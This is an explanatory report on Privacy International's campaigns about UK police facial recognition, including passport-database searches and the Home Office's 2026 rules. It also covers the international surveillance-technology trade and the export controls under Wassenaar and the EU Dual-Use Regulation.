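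The officer's decision, which supporters often cite as the safeguard against a bad match, does not always prevent a mistake. In the wrongful arrest of a man named Choudhury, both the software and the officers who checked its match were wrong. The force concluded that racial profiling was not to blame because the officers had made their own assessment of the images.

### The passport and immigration databases

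In August 2025, Privacy International's *Revealed* reported that police had been searching databases of people who had never been arrested. The passport database holds over 58 million searchable photographs and the immigration database about 92 million. Big Brother Watch obtained the figures through freedom of information requests, and PI published them as part of a joint campaign.

| Database | Period | Police face searches |
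|---|---|---|
| Passport | 2020 | 2 |
| Passport | 2023 | 417 |
| Passport | January to October 2024 | 377 |
| Immigration | 2023 | 16 |
| Immigration | 2024 | 102 |
| Immigration | January to mid-May 2025 | 34 |

The passport figures cover 31 forces. PI said that searches had "skyrocketed", which is true of the whole period, but passport searches rose only from about 35 a month in 2023 to 38 a month in 2024, and immigration searches fell slightly in early 2025. Police search both databases far less often than custody images, which they search 25,000 times a month.

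The size of the databases matters more than the number of searches. If software wrongly matched one stranger in a million, a single search of 58 million passport photographs would still return about 58 wrong people. PI found no public policy that meaningfully limited the searches, and no rule that officers must reasonably suspect the person they want to identify. The Home Office said it was working on a policy.

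The searches were not completely secret. In October 2023 the policing minister, Chris Philp, said publicly that the Home Office would ask forces to search the passport database for "crime generally", although the department later denied that this was happening. In Liberty Investigates' *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database*, the Met said retrospective searches had helped in investigations of murder, rape and assault. Investigating such crimes is a serious aim, and a law could limit passport searches to them.

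Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch and Nuno Guerreiro de Sousa, a technologist at PI, sent legal letters to the Home Office and the Met and called for a moratorium. PI relies partly on *S and Marper*, a 2008 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against keeping the DNA of people whose charges were dropped. PI reads the judgment as barring a national biometric database without a specific legal framework. The comparison is persuasive, but the state collected passport photographs for another lawful purpose, and a court would have to decide how much that matters.

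### PI's evidence on AI

PI sent its wider argument to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that same month. Privacy International (2025) wrote that it had "never seen a technology deployed in the UK with this level of abandon". It asked the committee to consider what each tool does, where officials use it, for what purpose and whom it affects, and did not ask for one set of rules for everything called AI. A program that transcribes calls and one that identifies demonstrators may use related techniques, but they raise very different questions of necessity and proportionality.

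PI also wants Parliament to treat AI as infrastructure, because a public body that builds its work around a supplier's system may be unable to stop using it. PI gave the example of HMRC, which in May 2025 defended its continued use of Fujitsu, the company behind the Post Office's faulty Horizon system, by saying that no other contractor could take over services that ran in Fujitsu's data centres. Policing may face a similar risk. Police are developing tools with the American company Palantir that would let investigators use AI on data extracted from phones, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026).

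PI also expects AI to increase data collection, because the tools are more useful with large datasets, which gives agencies a reason to keep more data. Data protection law may not prevent this. It gives extra protection to sensitive facts such as health or political opinion, but software can infer those facts from ordinary records. PI therefore asked for human rights assessments before and during use, independent oversight with audit powers, and explanations that companies cannot withhold as trade secrets. It doubted that any safeguards could make live facial recognition compatible with human rights.

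PI says that the law is almost always clear because it applies to any technology, yet it also says that facial recognition lacks a lawful basis. Both can be true if general law restricts what police may do and no specific law authorises them to use facial recognition. The government's later plans show that it thinks legal requirements already exist but are scattered.

In November 2026 PI extended its work to the intelligence agencies, which are outside the freedom of information system. PI's *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?* relies on public statements by the heads of GCHQ and MI6, evidence about the police, and practice in other countries. PI infers from these that British agencies probably use AI to combine public and private data, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. The agencies have confirmed using AI to analyse large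 amounts of data, but the more specific uses are PI's extrapolation.

PI mainly worries that the agencies will move from investigating known threats to predicting unknown ones, a shift it compares to going from "targeted spearfishing to trawling". Errors matter more here because a mistaken analysis could make someone a target. PI also found gaps in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, and in its full report it recommended prohibiting some uses of AI, especially in automated decision-making. Agencies could reply that they need AI because no staff could read all the material they lawfully hold. That supports using AI to sort and translate the material, but much less clearly supports using it to decide who is a threat.

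### The Home Office's plans

On 4 November 2026 the government announced new rules for police technology. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, called facial recognition "the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching". The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) sets out four main measures:

- A specific law will require police use of facial recognition to be intelligence-led and proportionate, and only where officers believe wanted people could be present.
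- An independent watchdog will advise on standards and scrutinise forces. In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force using a technology.
- Independent testers will have to check any technology used by law enforcement for bias by age, gender or race.
- A statutory code of practice will set rules for every force, with a separate code for private businesses.

The government is also spending £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans, so it plans to expand the technology's use as well as regulate it.

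Its main evidence was a pilot in Croydon, south London, where the Met used fixed live cameras between October 2025 and March 2026. The pilot led to 173 arrests, including people wanted for rape and kidnap. The Met reported that overall crime in the area fell by 10.5% on the previous year and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%.

The arrests are more direct evidence, because officers can trace each one to an alert. The before-and-after figures show only that recorded crime was lower while the cameras were there. Crime might have been falling across London, the Met might have sent more officers to Croydon, or offenders might have moved a few streets away. If police chose the area after an unusually bad year, crime was likely to fall somewhat anyway. A better test would compare Croydon with similar areas without cameras over the same months. If crime in those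 areas had fallen by 8%, for example, the cameras would probably explain only about 2.5 points of Croydon's drop.

The Home Office also cited the Notting Hill Carnival, where police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Supervising such people is a legitimate aim, but 79 of the 86 stops led to no such arrest, and the cameras had to scan the crowd to find the offenders.

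The plans meet, in outline, PI's demands for a clear legal basis, outside oversight and protection against discrimination. The testing rule may even cover predictive software, since it applies to any police technology. But the proposed condition for live use is loose, because officers in a busy city centre could nearly always believe that some wanted person might be present. The watchdog would also need a court's help to stop a force, and the announcement includes no commitment to the published human rights assessments that PI requested.

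PI wants a moratorium on passport and immigration searches, which the announcement does not cover. The two sides disagree in principle about live facial recognition, with PI doubting that the police can ever use it lawfully while the government buys more vans for it.

PI does not seem to have responded to the November plans. A month after the announcement, the newest item in the news list on its *Policing and Technology* page dated from the day before it. Earlier in 2026, PI had welcomed a legal framework in principle. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, the existing oversight official, backed the proposals but wanted more detail on safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

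The government plans to legislate through a Police Reform Bill covering England and Wales. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), which opened on 25 November, will examine whether police technologies deliver the benefits forces expect.

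## Who sells surveillance technology and how exports are controlled

Some of the companies that equip British police also sell abroad, sometimes to governments that jail their critics. Privacy International (PI) has tracked this trade since the 1990s. For *Big Brother Incorporated* (1995), volunteers used trade fair catalogues, annual reports and press stories to compile a directory of companies, their products and their known exports. More than 80 of the companies were British, which PI said made the UK the world leader. Over 70% of the companies that made and exported surveillance technology also exported arms or other military equipment.

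PI interpreted surveillance broadly in the directory. It named Codalex, a Canadian company, as a supplier to Nigeria, but the entry comes from a trade guide and describes military multiplex systems, which carry several signals over one link. The entry shows that Nigeria's armed forces used the company's communications equipment, but doesn't show that anyone used it to spy on dissidents. Tiananmen Square is a more direct example, because the Chinese authorities used British-made traffic cameras to record the student demonstrations, then broadcast the pictures on television to track the students down.

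Companies defended the trade by saying that technology is neutral, and PI replied that it can never be neutral where the law gives people no protection. The Beijing cameras support PI's reply, but they also show how hard export control is, since few officials would have thought to refuse a licence for traffic cameras.

PI overstated the case when it called the study the first investigation of the trade. PI's *The Global Surveillance Industry* (2016) acknowledges that the researcher Michael Klare wrote about an "international repression trade" in 1979 and that Amnesty International took up the subject soon afterwards.

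### From brochures to the Surveillance Industry Index

The Arab uprisings of 2011 revived the project. As governments fell, journalists and activists learned that European and American companies had supplied much of the security agencies' equipment. That December, PI and a British reporting group put company details and sales brochures online, as described in Privacy International's *Big Brother Incorporated database* (2011). Over 130 companies in 25 countries had handed out the brochures at trade shows closed to the public and the press, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The State of Surveillance* (2011).

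Privacy International's *The Surveillance Industry Index* introduced a larger database, launched in 2013, with 338 companies in 36 countries and 1,203 documents. PI later took the site down because a software bug might have let attackers reach users' details. In 2016 it relaunched the Index with Transparency Toolkit, a group that builds free software for collecting open data. The new version had 528 companies, 1,534 brochures and 607 reported exports.

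PI's staff first identified most of the companies by going to the same trade fairs. They found the rest through online searches, press reports and company registers. A company qualified only if it sold a surveillance product to government agencies, or to telecoms operators for government purposes. PI sorted the brochures into 11 types:

- internet monitoring, phone monitoring and location monitoring
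- intrusion, meaning tools for hacking phones and computers
- monitoring centres, which combine several feeds in one system
- biometrics, including facial recognition
- analysis software, which maps relationships and finds patterns
- audio and video surveillance
- supporting equipment such as vans, and counter-surveillance devices

The United States had the most companies, with 122, followed by the UK with 104. France came third, Germany had 41 and Israel had 27. Relative to population, Israel had about twice as many as the UK and eight times as many as the United States. Three quarters of the companies were headquartered in NATO countries.

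That last figure partly reflects where PI looked. Apart from those in South Africa, all the fairs took place in countries whose intelligence agencies cooperate with the US National Security Agency, and PI worked mostly from English-language sources. PI accepted that Chinese and Russian technology was probably under-represented. The fairs also concentrated on intercepting communications, so the Index has little on forensics and biometrics, the two fields that matter most to British policing.

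The export records have similar gaps. They come from leaks, journalism, technical research and government licence data, and in 2016 only Finland, Switzerland and the UK published useful licence statistics. A country that publishes its licences will therefore appear to export more than one that keeps them secret. A licence also permits a sale that may never happen. The 607 exports are useful as leads and as evidence about particular deals, but they cannot show the size of the trade or any country's share of it.

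Privacy International (PI) promised in 2016 to update the Index regularly, but its online explainer, *The Global Surveillance Industry*, still gives the company count for May 2016. In 2022 PI described much of the material as available through Transparency Toolkit. The Index is probably best treated as a picture of the industry in 2016. Others have built newer records. The Atlantic Council (2025) traced 561 entities in 46 countries, but its dataset covers only spyware and counts investors and individuals as well as companies. DAIR's *Surveillance Watch* describes an interactive map of the wider industry, to which users can submit missing entries.

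### How an export control works

Publicity alone does not stop a sale, so PI has also campaigned for export controls. A control normally works in four steps:

1. Governments agree on a list of items, each defined by its technical features. For surveillance tools they mostly do this through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement among 42 governments on which arms and dual-use items to control. A dual-use item has both civilian and military or security uses. Each government then has to put the list into law, and the EU does this for all its members.
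2. A company whose product matches an entry applies to its national authority for a licence, stating what it wants to sell, to whom and in which country.
3. Officials assess the risks, which can include the chance that the buyer will use the product for repression.
4. The authority grants or refuses the licence. Some licences cover one sale and others many. In October 2015 the UK gave one exporter an open licence to sell intrusion software or related technology to 11 countries, including Egypt and Saudi Arabia.

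A new kind of product escapes export licensing until governments add it to the control list, which can take years. A catch-all clause lets officials require a licence for an unlisted item if it is likely to be used for abuse. Italy used such a power in 2012 to control a sale to Syria, according to *A critical opportunity*, a 2015 paper by the Coalition Against Unlawful Surveillance Exports (CAUSE), which PI co-founded.

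The clearest case of PI's research helping to stop an export comes from Switzerland. In 2014 PI published documents showing that the Rapid Action Battalion, a Bangladeshi police unit that Human Rights Watch had called a "death squad", wanted to buy an IMSI catcher, a device that imitates a phone mast. PI and the Swiss magazine WOZ then found that NeoSoft, a manufacturer in Zurich, was hosting members of the unit. NeoSoft had not applied for the licence it would have needed to train them. The Swiss authorities referred the company to prosecutors, and an officer of the battalion later told reporters that Switzerland had halted the shipment.

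In May 2015 Switzerland went further and required officials to refuse licences for internet and phone monitoring equipment if they had reason to believe the buyer would use it for repression. By February 2016 they had refused licences to export IMSI catchers to Vietnam and Bangladesh. Swiss media reported that some surveillance companies had left the country, which supports both a common industry argument that strict national rules move the trade elsewhere and the case for shared rules across many countries.

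In the same year, the UK refused to license exports of IMSI catchers to Ethiopia and Pakistan on human rights grounds. But it granted 98 permanent and temporary licences for phone monitoring technology, for destinations including Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Turkmenistan.

### The 2013 controls and the security researchers

The Wassenaar governments added phone monitoring equipment to their export control list in 2012 and two more categories in December 2013. France proposed one, on internet monitoring (IP network surveillance), after the French company Amesys supplied such a system to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. Britain proposed the other, on intrusion software. The EU put both into law in January 2015.

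Privacy International's *A CAUSE worth fighting for* announced the CAUSE coalition, which PI and six other organisations, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, founded in April 2014. Human Rights Watch later wrote that the 2013 additions followed pressure from a coalition of rights groups, but CAUSE did not exist until four months after the vote. Its members were already lobbying before then, and PI had publicly called for export controls in 2011. They may have influenced the decision, though the scandal over Libya gave France a strong reason of its own.

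Wassenaar only partly suited the campaigners. Its purpose is international and regional security, so governments cannot list an item solely because buyers might use it to violate human rights. In a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2014), the coalition complained that the forum also shut out independent experts. That exclusion may help explain the problems with the entry on intrusion software.

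The drafters had tried to keep the rule narrow by controlling the systems that create, install and direct malicious programs, rather than the programs that run on victims' phones. Even so, when the US government published its version in 2015, it drew objections from security researchers, who look for flaws in software so that its makers can fix them. They feared that the wording would cover ordinary exchanges about vulnerabilities. For example, an American researcher who found a flaw in a South Korean phone and wrote a short program to prove it might have needed an export licence to send that program to the manufacturer. Every owner of the phone would have remained exposed while officials considered the application.

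The objection was sound, and the US government agreed to rework its rule and to seek new wording at Wassenaar. In February 2017 nine organisations, led by PI, wrote to the Wassenaar governments. EDRi's *Rights groups demand action on export controls* (2017) summarised their letter. The organisations wanted encryption removed from the list because it protects privacy. They also said that if nobody could draft a narrow enough definition, governments would probably have to leave out intrusion software and a proposed entry on forensic tools.

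This was a large concession, because intrusion software was among the products that had most alarmed PI. Removing encryption from the list would also have freed some surveillance systems from licensing, since they needed a licence only because they contained encryption. In December 2017 the governments kept intrusion software on the list but exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The United States brought its revised rule into force in 2022.

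PI continued to support the controls. In a February 2018 statement on PI's website, the coalition welcomed the 2013 additions. But PI later admitted in *Uncovering Big Brother Inc* that it had been "slow to anticipate" the damage such restrictions could do to security research.

### What the campaigners wanted from the EU

The CAUSE coalition turned to the EU because the EU could set binding rules without waiting for every Wassenaar government to agree. In June 2015 it asked for an EU control list independent of Wassenaar, a catch-all clause to cover new products, and explicit exemptions for security research. It wanted authorities to refuse licences by default and to publish the item, exporter, buyer, destination and decision for every application.

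The European Commission proposed a new law in 2016. WorldECR's *Human rights groups urge surveillance tech reform* reported that PI joined Amnesty International and others in an open letter while the EU institutions negotiated. The letter (Bahrain Center for Human Rights, *Open NGO Letter to EU Member States and Institutions*) asked the EU to require governments to refuse a licence where there was a substantial risk of abuse or the buyer's country had no adequate law on using the equipment.

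The resulting EU Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) took effect in September 2021. It contains a catch-all clause for surveillance technology and requires the Commission to publish an annual report on licensing. It directs governments to consider the risk of repression but does not oblige them to refuse export licences. Campaign groups called the regulation a missed opportunity.

The catch-all clause also relies heavily on exporters, who are supposed to notify the authority if they find a risk but have a commercial reason not to look for one. Germany's export office warns companies that deliberately looking away may count as knowing about the risk, and that "passivity does not protect". This is a sensible reading of the clause, but it is only guidance.

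Companies have generally argued that they sell lawful products to legitimate governments. Amesys said that Libya was a Western ally when it made the sale, and many governments did treat Libya as one at the time. Four Amesys executives face charges in France of complicity in torture, which they deny. In the 1970s a British supplier of phone-tapping equipment to Idi Amin's Uganda said that the government had thoroughly vetted its business. If so, the case shows that the value of government approval depends on the criteria officials apply.

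### What Human Rights Watch found

Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (May 2026) is the most thorough test of the Regulation so far. The group asked all 27 member states for the data on surveillance export licences that they had sent to the Commission. Seven supplied it. Eight authorities, two of them in Belgian regions, said they had reported no such exports in the previous five years. The other 12 requests failed, including those to France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters. Two governments asked the Commission how to reply, then refused in nearly the same words the Commission had sent them.

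The Commission's own reports could not fill the gap. Under guidelines it issued in January 2024, member states count applications by item and, separately, by destination. They report licences granted and refused only as totals. An invented example shows the effect. A country receives four applications in a year, two for intrusion software and two for phone interception equipment, and its authority grants three. The buyers could be either of the following:

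| Item | Applications | Buyer in case 1 | Buyer in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion software | 2 | Country A | Country B |
| Phone interception | 2 | Country B | Country A |

In both cases the authority reports two applications for each item and two for each destination, with three licences granted and one refused. If Country B imprisons journalists, nobody outside the authority can tell whether that country wanted to hack their phones or intercept their calls, or whether it received everything it asked for.

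The Commission told Human Rights Watch that few companies sold such items, so figures showing items by destination might identify them. Human Rights Watch replied that the Regulation already requires these figures and that they contain no company names. A reader might still guess the seller in a country with only one manufacturer, but the Commission could reduce that risk by combining small countries' figures, without separating items from destinations everywhere. The Commission's guidelines add that detailed figures could undercut a country that refuses a sale, presumably by alerting competitors to a willing buyer. That concern is partly justified for refusals, but much less so for sales that a government has already approved.

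Poland received applications for only one type of item, telecommunications interception systems, and refused none, so its 2023 licence for Rwanda must have been for those systems. Bulgaria's data on licences granted showed that in 2022 it had approved exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan. Earlier research had linked the governments of Rwanda and Azerbaijan to the use of spyware against journalists.

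Human Rights Watch describes these as exports, but PI's caution about licences applies here too. The data also do not show who received the equipment or what they did with it. There is strong evidence, however, that two EU governments approved sales to states with a known record of surveillance abuses. Poland's ministry said that several agencies had reviewed the Rwandan sale and found no risk of human rights violations. Given Rwanda's record, the ministry needed to explain how the agencies reached this conclusion, but it did not. Bulgaria said it had "zero tolerance for abuses" but would not discuss the sales, citing commercial secrecy.

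### Phone extraction and facial recognition

MSAB, the Swedish supplier of phone extraction tools, shows another limit of the rules. Trade data indicate that it has exported such tools to India every year since 2023. Indian authorities have been accused of hacking activists' and journalists' devices, although Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that anyone had used MSAB's products against dissent there.

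Sweden reported no applications for surveillance exports in 2023. Its export authority explained that extraction tools may fall outside the rules because the Regulation covers only items "specially designed" for covert surveillance. The Commission's guidelines of October 2024 include forensic tools among six controlled categories but keep that condition. The condition makes some sense because people usually know when police have taken their phone, but they may not know what police have copied, and a journalist's sources will not know that police have their messages.

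Facial recognition is not on the control list. The October 2024 guidelines give it, along with emotion recognition and location trackers, as an example of unlisted technology that may call for vigilance under the catch-all clause. A company therefore needs a licence to export it only if its own checks or the authorities identify a risk of serious abuse. The technologies at the centre of PI's work on British policing are among those that the EU's export rules control least strictly.

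Under the Regulation, the Commission's evaluation was due to begin in September 2026, but the Commission told Human Rights Watch that it would start as early as May. Human Rights Watch wants the evaluation to lead to mandatory checks by exporters and to the publication of each application's exporter, buyer, value and outcome. CAUSE made similar requests in 2015.

Any changes to the EU rules will have little direct effect on most British exporters. After Brexit, Great Britain kept the EU's 2009 regulation as domestic law, so in the UK the 2021 Regulation and its surveillance catch-all apply only in Northern Ireland. Ministers can still require a licence for an unlisted item on human rights grounds, but exporters have no general duty to alert them to the risk. British policy is stricter in other respects. Under criteria revised in December 2021, the government will not license a sale if it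 finds a clear risk that the buyer might use the item for internal repression. British licensing data have also linked items to destinations since 2015, so PI could tell that the UK had refused IMSI catchers for Ethiopia and approved phone monitoring equipment for Egypt.
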